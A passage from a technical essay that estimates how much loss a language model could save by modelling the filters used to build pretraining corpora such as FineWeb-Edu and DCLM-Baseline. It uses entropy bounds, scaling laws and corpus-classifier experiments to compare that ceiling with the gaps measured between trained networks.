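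If half the documents in a corpus come from a raw pool and half from a filtered version of it with Z = 0.1, labelling each document with its source saves 0.60 nats per filtered document and an average of 0.45 per raw document, or 0.53 overall. The saving is less than 0.69 because the text of a document that passes the filter does not determine which half it came from.

A label with more values has a higher limit, unless one value is much more common than the rest. Olmo 3's main training mix has six sources, so a source label could have an entropy of up to 1.79 nats. But web pages make up 81% of the documents and code another 14%, which reduces the entropy to 0.63 nats. The limit for a single document with a rare label is much higher. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.11% of the documents, so one of these documents could gain up to 6.8 nats.

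If a program calculates the label from the text alone, P(l | x) is 1 and the gain reaches its limit. Ettinger and colleagues sort documents into 20 quality tiers of equal size. Supplying the tier would save 3.00 nats on each document in the unweighted pool, the same as for a hard filter that accepts 5%. But if the model also had to predict the tier, that would add 3.00 nats of loss per document and leave the total unchanged.

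Web addresses can carry far more information than knowledge of any filter in the published pipelines, so they could save more loss. FineWeb stores the address of every page alongside its text. Ten billion equally likely addresses have an entropy of 23 nats, and many addresses contain words from the page's title. The saving would still be small on a long page, at most 0.023 nats per token at 1,000 tokens.

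The quality scores and topic labels in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* did not noticeably speed up training, but they could still have saved a few nats at the start of each document, because training speed does not measure how much information a label carries. Measuring the saving requires comparing the loss on the same held-out documents with and without their labels, using models trained on both cases. A model trained only on labelled documents may do badly without labels because it has never seen unlabelled ones, which would make the labels look more informative than they are.

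## What trained models gain, compared with the ceiling

Mansour and Heckel trained a network with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb, and an identical one on as many tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that the educational classifier accepts. On 1,000 unseen sequences from FineWeb-Edu, the FineWeb network had a perplexity of 28.9 and the FineWeb-Edu network had 23.7. The difference in loss is ln(28.9/23.7), or 0.198 nats per token.

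Their samples also narrow the estimate of this pair's ceiling. FineWeb documents averaged 700 tokens and FineWeb-Edu documents 1,059, so keeping 8.7% of tokens means keeping about 5.7% of documents, which is Z. The ceiling is then 2.86 nats per document, or 0.0027 per token. The measured gain for a document of average length is 210 nats, about 70 times the ceiling.

The bound still holds, because it applies only to ideal predictors, and the FineWeb network is especially far from ideal on educational text.

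### Where the excess comes from

Let m_p(d) be the probability that a network trained on the pool gives to document d, and m_q(d) the probability from a network trained on accepted text. For any accepted document,

ln [m_q(d)/m_p(d)] = ln [q(d)/p(d)] + ln [p(d)/m_p(d)] − ln [q(d)/m_q(d)]

The term ln [q(d)/p(d)] is −ln Z for every accepted document, so averaging over the accepted corpus gives

mean gain = −ln Z + Σ q(d) ln [p(d)/m_p(d)] − KL(q‖m_q)

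The sum in the middle is the pool network's error relative to p on accepted documents, and KL(q‖m_q) is the remaining error of the network trained on accepted text. The mean gain exceeds the ceiling whenever the first error is larger than the second.

The pool of two-word documents, with "pills" banned, shows the sum at work. Suppose the two networks assign these probabilities:

| Document | Pool | Pool network | Accepted corpus | Accepted-text network |
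|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap pills | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| cheap tea | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| green pills | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| green tea | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The mean gain is 1.56 nats, more than twice the ceiling of 0.69. The pool network's probability for "cheap tea" is right, but its probability for "green tea" is much too low, which adds 0.88 nats to the gain on average. The accepted-text network's error subtracts 0.01.

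The middle term can also be negative. If a pool network produced clean prose too often, it would predict accepted documents better than p does, and the gain would fall short of the ceiling.

In practice, there are two reasons to expect a positive term. First, the pool network has limited capacity, and accepted documents contribute only a small share of its training loss, so training uses most of its parameters for other text. Second, the FineWeb-Edu network trains on over eleven times as much of the kind of text in the test. It gets 3.2 billion tokens from pages that the educational classifier would accept, whereas a run of 3.2 billion FineWeb tokens includes only about 280 million. This extra training would be an advantage even if somebody had chosen the text without a filter.

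### How large the errors are

Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many networks, give a rough size for these errors. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 88 networks on each of six corpora, including FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The networks had between 20 million and 1.7 billion parameters. For N parameters and D training tokens, the fitted loss per token is

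L = E + [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, so the rest of the formula estimates the network's error. For FineWeb-Edu, the fit gives E = 1.97, A = 6.68 × 10⁷, B = 8.90 × 10⁸, α = 0.41 and β = 0.46. The errors in the table are calculated from these values. The larger network matches one that Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained to check whether the formula extrapolates.

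| Parameters | Training tokens | Error (nats per token) | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 3.2 billion | 0.87 | about 320 |
| 3.3 billion | 50 billion | 0.25 | about 90 |

Even for the larger network, changing the error by about 1% changes the loss as much as modelling the entire filter would. The difference in loss between two trained networks is therefore mostly due to the difference in their errors.

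The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much the FineWeb network learned from pages that the classifier would reject. If those pages had taught it nothing about educational text, it would perform like a network trained on 280 million FineWeb-Edu tokens, with an error of 1.82 nats per token instead of 0.87, a gap of 0.95. The measured gap is 0.20, which the formula predicts for about 1.3 billion FineWeb-Edu tokens. On this estimate, an average FineWeb token was worth 0.4 FineWeb-Edu tokens, although fewer than one in ten came from a page the classifier would accept.

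If that ratio also held for 3.3 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens, the gap would be 0.055 nats per token, still about 20 times the ceiling. The ratio may not hold, and the estimate applies a formula from one group's tokenizer and training set-up to another's. Still, it suggests that the gap shrinks with scale but remains much larger than the part the filter could explain.

The fitted value of E is 2.17 for FineWeb and 1.97 for FineWeb-Edu. The difference of 0.20 compares losses on two different bodies of text and mainly reflects that educational pages are easier to predict, so it is not a direct measure of the filter's effect. It matches the gap that Mansour and Heckel measured only by coincidence. The two-word example also shows that a difference in entropy is not the same as the gain from conditioning. The pool has an entropy of 1.16 nats and its accepted corpus 0.61, a difference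 of 0.55, while the gain is 0.69.

The relevant limit is the loss on FineWeb-Edu of a network trained on FineWeb with unlimited parameters and data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues define such transfer limits and fit them for pairs of corpora. They find that a transfer limit can be well above the loss from training on the test corpus directly, even when the corpora look similar. For FineWeb and its filtered subset FineWeb-Edu, however, the bound limits this gap to at most about 2.44 nats over the 512 tokens their networks read at a time, or 0.005 nats per token. A larger gap in a fitted curve for this pair would have to come from the fit or from training that fell short of the ideal.

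The fits are not precise enough to test this. The group also fitted a second formula, which gives E as 2.00 for FineWeb-Edu and 2.15 for FineWeb. These limits differ from the first formula's by 0.02 to 0.03 nats per token, several times the gap in question. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call the limit "a fundamentally difficult quantity to estimate".

### Losses across corpora

Mansour and Heckel trained networks on seven web corpora in all, and one more on a mixture with equal amounts of each. Every network saw 3.2 billion tokens. Some of their results on FineWeb-Edu text are:

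| Training corpus | Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | Extra loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 23.7 | 0 |
| Mixture of all seven | 26.4 | 0.11 |
| FineWeb | 28.9 | 0.20 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 28.9 | 0.20 |
| RefinedWeb | 29.5 | 0.22 |
| C4 | 31.4 | 0.28 |

The mixture is a useful check because an ideal predictor of it would have almost no extra loss on FineWeb-Edu. About a tenth of the mixture's documents come from FineWeb-Edu, so the ideal predictor gives each of them at least a tenth of the probability that q does. This adds at most about 2.3 nats per document to the loss, or 0.002 per token. The trained network's loss rose by 0.11 per token, roughly 50 times as much. Nearly all of this increase must be error, since the network was trained on far less FineWeb-Edu text and had to fit six other corpora with the same number of parameters.

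Training on DCLM-Baseline prepared a network for FineWeb-Edu text just as well as training on FineWeb, the pool from which FineWeb-Edu was filtered. DCLM-Baseline's classifier favours explanations and answers to questions, so this may be another effect of exposure to similar text.

The FineWeb-Edu network did worse on FineWeb text, with a perplexity of 45.1 compared with 34.4 for the FineWeb network. Its loss on the pool was therefore 0.27 nats per token higher, which is more than it gained on the accepted corpus. The ceiling does not limit this increase.

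Some gaps between corpora have little to do with accepting or rejecting documents. On DCLM-Baseline text, the network trained on RefinedWeb had a loss 0.34 nats per token higher than the network trained on DCLM-Baseline. RefinedWeb is a rough stand-in for DCLM-Baseline's pool, because Li and colleagues reproduced its heuristic rules. But they extracted the text with a different program, which Mansour and Heckel note very often inserts line breaks between sentences. A network that has not seen this formatting predicts it poorly on every page, and the filter's retention rate does not limit the added loss.

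Penedo and colleagues made a similar comparison with larger networks, each with 1.71 billion parameters. They trained one on FineWeb and the other on FineWeb-Edu, then measured the perplexity of both on Paloma, a benchmark that covers many kinds of text. Both networks use the same tokenizer, so the logarithm of the perplexity ratio is the gain per token.

| Test text | FineWeb network | FineWeb-Edu network | Gain from FineWeb-Edu (nats per token) |
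|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 32.3 | 23.4 | 0.32 |
| Wikipedia, mathematics and logic | 12.7 | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| Academic papers (peS2o) | 12.2 | 10.2 | 0.18 |
| Wikipedia (RedPajama) | 8.7 | 8.6 | 0.02 |
| Common Crawl (Dolma) | 14.5 | 18.3 | −0.23 |
| Reddit (Dolma) | 23.8 | 29.9 | −0.23 |
| Tweets, African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | −0.85 |

None of these test sets is a sample of FineWeb-Edu, so the average gain on them is not an estimate of KL(q‖p). But the bound applies to any single document that the filter would accept, whatever its source. If the classifier would accept a given arXiv paper, an ideal predictor gains 2.86 nats on the whole paper by conditioning. At 0.32 nats per token, the trained network gains that much in the first nine tokens. The group chose not to remove test documents from the training data, to see how well each corpus covers each domain. Some of the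 differences may therefore come from pages that only one network was trained on.

Other work supports the view that the gaps depend mainly on the networks' training data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained networks of about 420 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, C4 or a version of the Pile, which combines web text with other sources. They measured the loss on held-out samples from five corpora and, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, plotted the loss on one corpus against the loss on another. Changing the training corpus shifted the curve substantially. Replacing the standard transformer with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, made little difference, and changing the number of parameters made hardly any. Even deduplicating the Pile shifted the curve slightly.

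This fits the decomposition well. If two architectures with the same training data and training loss also have similar losses on other data, the error terms must depend mostly on the training data. However, none of the three training corpora in that study is the pool from which another was filtered.

The models and corpora needed for a cleaner measurement already exist. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 networks on 25 corpora, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds. Several of the corpora are filtered versions of another in the set. For example, one corpus combines RefinedWeb with Common Crawl text from Dolma, and others keep the top 10% or 20% of its documents, as ranked by Li and colleagues' classifier. Another keeps the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline, as ranked by FineWeb-Edu's classifier. If that 3% is a share of documents,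 the ceiling is 3.51 nats per document.

The study uses the networks to predict benchmark accuracy, but Magnusson and colleagues released every network, so anyone could run a pool network and a filtered-corpus network on the same accepted documents and see how the gap changes over the 14 sizes. The first run at each size used 100 training tokens per parameter, so comparing these runs would show the combined effect of more parameters and more data. Below 1 billion parameters, the other two runs at each size stopped after a quarter of the planned computation. The excess should shrink as the networks grow, but a loss comparison alone would not show how much of the remaining gap comes from the filter.

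### Measuring the filter with a network's own samples

One can isolate the filter's effect by conditioning a single trained network instead of comparing two. Let s be the probability that a document sampled from a network m, without any prompt, passes a hard filter. Conditioning m on acceptance changes the probability of an accepted document d from m(d) to m(d)/s, so its log-likelihood rises by exactly −ln s.

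This is the original derivation with m in place of p. It holds however bad the network is, because conditioning does not change the network's errors about the relative frequency of accepted documents. It does not use the pool probabilities p(d), which nobody can calculate for real text.

A network already trained on accepted text could still gain −ln s by assigning no probability to text the filter rejects. This gain is 0.105 nats per document if 90% of the network's samples pass the filter, and 0.010 nats if 99% pass.

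Running the test on both networks splits the gain between them into a filter part and a remainder. Let s_p and s_q be the pass rates of the pool network and the accepted-text network. Then

mean gain = ln(s_q/s_p) + [KL(q‖m_p given acceptance) − KL(q‖m_q given acceptance)]

The term ln(s_q/s_p) measures how much training on accepted text has shifted probability from rejected documents to accepted ones. The bracket compares how well the two networks predict accepted documents once both are restricted to them. In the two-word example, the pool network gives the accepted documents a total probability of 0.25, and the network trained on accepted text gives them 1. So ln(s_q/s_p) is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and the bracket adds 0.18, for the same total of 1.56.

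The filter part is larger than the ceiling of 0.69 in this example because the pool network puts too much probability on "pills". Real networks may show the same effect. A small network that often produces incoherent text could have a pass rate well below Z, and some of the gain from conditioning would then come from excluding that text.

For FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, suppose the pool network's pass rate equals the Z of 5.7% and the other network's is 90%. Modelling the filter would then account for 2.76 nats per document, just over 1% of the measured gain of about 210 nats.

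Drawing 8,192 samples is enough to estimate −ln s accurately unless the filter is very strict. The standard error is 0.004 nats at a true pass rate of 90% and 0.03 nats at 10%. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, about eight samples would pass, and the standard error would be about 0.35 nats.

The samples must come from the network's actual distribution. Many text-generation programs discard unlikely tokens or sharpen the probabilities, which makes the output cleaner and would probably raise the pass rate. Sampling must also start from a proper point, such as the marker that separates documents in the training data. A network trained only on windows cut from the middle of a text stream, without markers, has no well-defined probability for a whole document.

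Long documents are harder to handle. FineWeb-Edu documents in Mansour and Heckel's sample have a median of 597 tokens, but the longest has about 120,000, and their networks process only 2,048 at a time. Sampling a longer document requires dropping earlier text as the window moves, and the result depends on how this is done. Stopping at 2,048 tokens means running the filter on an unfinished page. This doesn't affect FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which uses only the first 512 tokens of its own tokenization, but a rule about the share of duplicated lines could give a different result on the complete page.

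Networks also sometimes fall into loops when they write at length, and a repetition rule would reject many of these samples. The value of −ln s would still be correct for that network, but part of it would measure the gain from suppressing loops, which were never common in the pool.

Finally, the test only works for filters that can run on generated text. A sample has no web address or HTML, so the test can cover a quality classifier or a punctuation rule but not a domain blocklist.

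It is unclear whether anyone has run this test with a corpus's actual filter. Mansour and Heckel ran a related test, in which they sampled from trained networks and sorted the samples with a classifier that tells corpora apart.

### Fingerprints of the corpora

Their classifier is a 160-million-parameter network, first trained to predict text and then fine-tuned to identify the corpus a sequence came from. They fine-tuned it on 160 million tokens from each corpus and tested it on 8,192 unseen sequences from each.

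| Corpora to tell apart | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb, FineWeb-Edu | 78.1% | 50% |
| C4, FineWeb | 87.4% | 50% |
| DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb | 99.2% | 50% |
| C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb | 74.8% | 33% |
| C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb, Dolma, RedPajama-V2 | 60.7% | 20% |

People find this difficult. Two machine-learning researchers studied examples from C4 and FineWeb and then sorted 50 unlabelled sequences from each. They averaged 63%.

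Much of the signal is formatting. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar features from C4 and FineWeb, the classifier's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. Word frequencies alone gave 63.5%. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote both corpora sentence by sentence and kept the format, accuracy was still 83.2%, but it fell to 66.0% when the prompt discouraged unnecessary formatting. Such differences between C4 and FineWeb can come from extraction and line editing as well as from the choice of documents.

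FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu differ mainly by one hard filter, so the best possible classifier for this pair would label a document FineWeb-Edu whenever it passes the filter. It would be right about every FineWeb-Edu document and wrong only about the 5.7% of FineWeb documents that also pass. In a test with equal numbers from both corpora, its accuracy would be about 97%.

The real classifier, at 78% accuracy, is far from reconstructing the filter, but it captures some of the information. It labels FineWeb-Edu documents as FineWeb-Edu 56 percentage points more often than it gives FineWeb documents that label. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard lower bound on KL divergence, its outputs must therefore carry at least 2 × 0.56², or 0.63 nats, of the 2.86 available per document. A stronger classifier might capture more, since on C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, fine-tuning a network with 8 billion parameters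 raised accuracy from 73% to 82% with the same amount of training text.

Such a classifier is trained on labelled examples of both corpora, whereas a language model trained on FineWeb-Edu gets only accepted pages. To test whether language models also learn the fingerprints, Mansour and Heckel sampled 8,192 texts from each of three published models trained on a single corpus: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched 89.2% of these texts to the right corpus, almost the same as its 89.8% on real documents.

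Each sample began with one token drawn from the distribution of first tokens in the model's training corpus, and the model generated the rest. A test of acceptance would therefore miss any mistake the model makes about the first token.

Another experiment used two models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on parts of SlimPajama, a corpus with seven sources. A classifier sorted the models' generated texts by source, and the shares roughly matched the training mixture, although the classifier confused C4 with other Common Crawl text. One of the models was trained without arXiv papers or Stack Exchange posts, and almost none of its texts resembled either.

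These results are good evidence that language models learn the distribution of their training corpus closely enough to reproduce its peculiarities, as fitting q requires. But the 89% doesn't measure how many generated pages would pass the filter, because a page can resemble FineWeb-Edu more than RefinedWeb or DCLM-Baseline and still score below the educational threshold. Every real FineWeb-Edu page passes its filter by construction, so a model that matches real pages on the classifier's test could still gain from conditioning.

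Fitting q is also different from imitating the good examples that a quality classifier was trained on. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that filtered text isn't made useful by being closer to those examples. These classifiers favour text that is far from most of the low-quality data, and that text need not look much like the high-quality set. A model trained on the filtered text learns the kind of text the classifier accepts.

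The sampling experiments cannot show whether a network represents the filter, because a network that had only learned the frequencies of accepted text would produce the same pages. Its loss on rejected text is more informative. In Penedo and colleagues' comparison, the FineWeb-Edu network's loss on ordinary Common Crawl text was 0.23 nats per token higher than the FineWeb network's, or about 480 nats over a window of 2,048 tokens. If the FineWeb-Edu network had given even 1% weight to a model of the web as good as the FineWeb network, the gap would have been at most 4.61 nats over the whole window. The network evidently contains no such model, which is unsurprising because it was never trained on the rejected pages.

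A network could instead model the web well in general but assign extremely low probability to pages the filter would reject, which could also add hundreds of nats of loss. This extra loss would be concentrated on tokens that make rejection more likely, such as the start of an advertisement, whereas a network that merely models the subject poorly would have higher loss throughout the page. Average perplexity cannot distinguish these two cases, but the losses on single tokens could.

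## Whether a gain of this size matters

Modelling the whole DCLM-Baseline pipeline can save at most about 0.0036 nats per token, and modelling its quality classifier alone about 0.0019. Developers normally lower the loss by training a larger network or using more text, so one way to value such a saving is to calculate how much extra compute would achieve the same reduction.

### The gain in compute

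Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, provide a recent scaling law for filtered web text. They trained networks with 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, with the same tokenizer as DCLM-Baseline. For N parameters and D training tokens, their formula for the loss per token is

L = E + uᵏ, where u = A/N^α + B/D^β

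The fitted values are E = 1.03, A = 23,430, α = 0.491, B = 4,630, β = 0.3496 and k = 0.4105. The slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of D gives the value of extra data:

−dL/d(ln D) = k β u^(k−1) B/D^β

One of the standard sizes in the DCLM competition, called 7B-1x, has 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens. At that size, the parameter term in u is 0.346 and the data term is 0.590, so u is 0.936 and the slope is

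0.4105 × 0.3496 × 0.936^(−0.5895) × 0.590 = 0.088

One per cent more data therefore lowers the loss by about 0.00088 nats per token. Matching a gain of 0.0036 takes 4.1% more data (0.0036/0.088), or 5.6 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so it also rises by 4.1%. Li and colleagues estimate that a 7B-1x run takes 3,700 hours on an H100 processor, and the extra data would add about 150 hours.

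The answer depends on the scaling law. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, introduced the formula that Ajroldi and colleagues use, and fitted it to their own networks, trained on 60% educational web text, 30% code and 10% mathematics. They compared it with the older additive formula, in which k is 1. The older formula comes from the 2022 study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted it to data that they reconstructed from one of that study's figures. The additive formula is still widely used, and their version of it is

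L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table shows how much more data or how many more parameters would lower the loss by 0.0036 nats per token at the 7B-1x scale. It includes the FineWeb-Edu fit by Brandfonbrener and colleagues.

| Scaling law | Extra tokens | Extra parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ajroldi and colleagues | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Videau and colleagues, k = 0.31 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
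| Videau and colleagues, k = 1 | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | 16% | 7.1% |

In the last fit, most of the remaining error comes from the number of parameters, so extra data reduces it only slightly. If a developer chooses the option that needs less compute in each row, the gain is equivalent to between 3% and 7% of the compute. The classifier's share of the gain is equivalent to about half that.

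All these laws are extrapolated to some degree, since none of the fits to web text includes a network as large as 6.9 billion parameters. When Videau and colleagues tested theirs on three runs with 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters, the additive formula's predictions were off by 5.2% on average and the newer formula's by 0.7%. Even a 0.7% error in a loss of about 2.1 nats is 0.015 nats, four times the gain in question. But the compute estimate needs only the slope of the curve, so an error in the curve's height matters less.

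### Why the gain is worth more at larger scale

The ceiling per token depends on the filter and the length of the documents, and stays the same however large the network is. The loss curve flattens as compute grows, so each further reduction costs more. For the best combination of N and D at each amount of compute C, Ajroldi and colleagues give

L = 1.030 + 60.894 C^(−0.084)

The slope of the loss with respect to ln C is 0.084 times the second term, so a gain of g nats is equivalent to increasing ln C by about g divided by that slope.

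| Training compute (operations) | Slope | Compute worth 0.0036 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 × 10²¹ (7B-1x) | 0.076 | 4.7% |
| 5.7 × 10²³ | 0.052 | 7.0% |
| 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.035 | about 10% |

In the last row, 10% of the compute is about a thousand times as much as an entire 7B-1x run. Under the law by Besiroglu and colleagues, which flattens faster, the value would be 13% in the second row and roughly 30% in the third. The difference comes largely from E, the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. Videau and colleagues point out that existing runs determine the total loss well, but not how much of it is E. A higher E would make the curve flatter at large scale and the gain more valuable.

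Developers also often train a fairly small network on far more data than these laws recommend, because a smaller network is cheaper to run afterwards. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the amounts for Llama 3 8B, the formula by Ajroldi and colleagues implies that gaining 0.0036 nats would take either 13% more data or 3.4% more parameters. Both figures are rough, because the token count is 50 times the largest in their experiments.

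These percentages compare a predictor that doesn't model the filter at all with one that models it perfectly. A network trained on accepted text already assigns such text higher probability, so it has less to gain. If 90% of its unprompted samples pass the filter, ruling out the rest would reduce the loss by 0.105 nats per document, or about 0.00009 per token. At the 7B-1x scale, that is equivalent to 0.1% of the compute.

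### Whether anyone could detect it

Two training runs with identical settings end with slightly different losses if they start from different random weights or read the documents in a different order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), networks with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens had a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 nats per token when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the document order varied. Each figure comes from five runs.

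The ceiling for the whole DCLM-Baseline pipeline is 0.0036, less than half of that standard deviation of 0.0082. A researcher comparing two training methods would need about 42 runs of each for a difference of 0.0036 to reach twice its standard error, and about 150 runs of each for the classifier's 0.0019.

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports variation of a similar size, measured as the average gap between two runs' smoothed loss curves over training. Changing a seed produced gaps of more than 0.01 nats, while runs of 124-million-parameter networks with the same seeds and matched effective learning rates differed by only 0.0018 to 0.0026 nats. Fixing the seeds can therefore remove much of the noise when two runs are otherwise very similar. It helps less when comparing two corpora, because the networks train on different documents from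 the first step.

Both measurements come from small networks, and the noise in a large run may be lower. If the standard deviation were 0.001, one run of each kind would suffice to detect a difference of 0.0036, which would be 2.5 times its standard error. But two networks trained on different corpora also differ in how well they model the text, and that difference is usually much larger than the ceiling.

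Conditioning a single network on its own samples avoids this problem, because both sides of the comparison use the same weights, so variation between seeds cancels. With 8,192 samples and a pass rate of 10%, the standard error is 0.03 nats per document, or about 0.00003 nats per token. A saving too small to detect by comparing training runs can therefore be easy to measure within one network.

### The saving over a whole corpus

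Any predictor can be used to compress a document to about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability it gives the document, so lower total loss means a smaller compressed file. Modelling the DCLM-Baseline pipeline saves 4.27 nats per document. Over 3.2 billion documents, that is 13.7 billion nats, which is 19.7 billion bits or about 2.5 gigabytes. The classifier's 2.30 nats per document account for 1.3 gigabytes of this. At 2 nats per token, the compressed corpus would take about 1.4 terabytes, so the saving is about 0.2% of the file.

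A fair comparison also has to count the length of the compression program. If describing the filter takes fewer bits than modelling it saves, the shortest description of the corpus should include the filter or something equivalent. This is a reason to expect a learner that compresses well to represent the filter.

The classifier's file might not pass this test. FastText, the program behind the classifier, stores a list of numbers for each word and for each slot in a table of word pairs. By default, each list has 100 four-byte numbers and the table has two million slots, so the table takes up 0.8 gigabytes. Four million distinct words in the training examples would add 1.6 gigabytes. The resulting 2.4-gigabyte file would be larger than the 1.3 gigabytes that the classifier saves.

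However, most of such a file is unnecessary. FastText averages the lists for all the words and word pairs in a document, then applies a linear rule to choose between two classes. The result therefore depends on only one number for each word or slot, the sum of its 100 numbers weighted by that rule. Six million such numbers and the spellings of the words fit into about 0.06 gigabytes.

A description of how to train the classifier is even shorter if the training examples are already available. The program's settings, the choice of examples and the cut-off fit on a few pages. If the description also includes the roughly 400,000 examples, it grows to about 0.13 gigabytes, assuming 900 tokens per example and 2 nats per token. Either way, the description is much smaller than the saving.

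The argument is strongest for simple rules. Modelling C4's ban on curly brackets could save at most about 0.03 nats per document, but modelling a similar rule over 3.2 billion documents would save 17 megabytes, and the rule takes one line of code.

Whether a filter is worth describing also depends on how much text the learner reads. A 7B-1x run covers about 116 million documents of DCLM-Baseline's average length. Modelling the classifier could save at most 0.048 gigabytes over these documents, slightly less than the size of the classifier's compact version. Only the short recipe would clearly be worth including, and only for a learner that already had the examples.

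### Why a network may still not represent the filter

A network can fit q through many separate statistics. It can learn that advertisements are rare, that explanations are common and that most pages are in English, without combining these facts into a score or a decision. Each fact lowers the loss by itself. Explicit knowledge of the filter then lowers the loss further only by capturing what these statistics miss.

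Suppose that statistics about language, topic and style capture 90% of the classifier's 2.30 nats. The remaining 0.23 nats per document add up to 0.13 gigabytes over the whole corpus, about twice the length of the compact classifier. If the statistics capture 99%, the remainder is 0.013 gigabytes, and a separate description of the classifier would take more space than it saves. The true share is unknown. Mansour and Heckel's success in telling corpora apart shows that ordinary features of the text carry a good part of the information, but this gives only a lower bound on the share.

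A network also has to represent language and topic anyway to predict the next word. Once it has inferred that a page is a biology lesson, it needs only to adjust its estimate of how often such lessons occur. That adjustment takes few extra bits and would look the same if biology lessons had been common on the web to begin with.

Training by gradient descent is also a poor approximation to ideal compression. It changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss on the current batch, and that loss does not include the length of the network's description. A mechanism that computed a classifier's score might be useful only once all its parts were in place, whereas adjusting the predicted frequency of a single word helps at once. Learning the filter also competes with everything else the model could learn. In the fit by Ajroldi and colleagues, further scaling could remove about 0.97 nats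 per token of loss at the 7B-1x scale, which is 270 times the ceiling.

The training signal is stronger at the start of a document, where tokens can gain 0.1 nats each. A network could therefore learn quite quickly which openings are typical of accepted pages, but it could do so without representing the cut-off of a particular classifier. The compression argument makes it plausible that large networks learn simple formatting rules, because the rule is nearly the same thing as the useful statistic. It gives much less reason to expect them to learn a classifier that adds up weak evidence from millions of words and word pairs.

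### Small ceilings and large changes in behaviour

The ceiling limits how much a predictor gains from knowing that its text was filtered, not how much the choice of text changes what a trained network can do. Li and colleagues tested several versions of their quality classifier by training 7B-1x networks on the documents that each version accepted. CORE is the average score on 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge on which guessing scores about 25.

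| Good examples for the classifier | Documents kept | Ceiling (nats) | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 10% | 2.30 | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| The same | 15% | 1.90 | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| The same | 20% | 1.61 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Imitation of GPT-3's reference data | 10% | 2.30 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 2.30 | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 2.30 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

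Four of these filters have the same ceiling, yet their CORE scores differ by up to 6.3 points. Changing the threshold for the best classifier from 20% to 10% raised the score by 2.3 points. Adding a filter can also lower the score. Networks with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 on CORE when trained on text that had passed only the heuristic rules. Keeping the top fifth by PageRank lowered the score to 26.1, while the best fastText classifier raised it to 30.2.

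Small differences in these scores deserve caution, particularly on MMLU, where several networks scored close to chance. Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore variation between runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds for 1.3-billion-parameter networks trained on 100 billion tokens. It still varied substantially when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed.

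The difference between complete corpora is larger. Li and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter networks on 280 billion tokens each, one from FineWeb-Edu and the other from DCLM-Baseline. The FineWeb-Edu network scored 41.9 on CORE and 37.3 on MMLU, and the DCLM-Baseline network scored 48.9 and 50.8. The two corpora have similar ceilings when measured from the raw crawl, and FineWeb-Edu's is probably higher.

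The DCLM-Baseline network also scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained with about seven times as much compute. The training data may not explain all of that difference, but choosing documents well seems to save far more compute than the few per cent that correspond to the ceiling.

### Repeating filtered text

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a large training budget may have to repeat documents several times. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM-Baseline with one pass over the ten times larger corpus from which the classifier selected it, using the same total number of training tokens. The ten passes gave better CORE scores at several compute budgets, provided that training used stronger weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero and so discourages memorisation.

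In the largest experiment, networks with 12.6 billion parameters were trained on 252 billion tokens in total. The table gives their CORE scores, here as fractions of 1, for different numbers of passes over DCLM-Baseline text.

| Passes | Unique tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
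| 5 | 50 billion | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

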